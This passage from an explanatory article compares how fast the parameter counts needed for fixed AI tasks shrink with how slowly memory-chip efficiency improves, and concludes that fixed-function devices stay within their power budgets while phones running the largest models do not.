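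The second is that developers keep fitting the same abilities into fewer parameters. If the number needed for a fixed task keeps halving about every 11 months, as in Li's example, the memory energy for that task falls by more than half each year, and less than a tenth of that improvement comes from the memory chips. A car that recognises pedestrians or a phone that transcribes speech can then stay within its power budget even if memory never improves again. But a phone meant to run the best available model can't stay within its budget, because the largest open models grow by 60% a year while its memory becomes only 6% more efficient each year.
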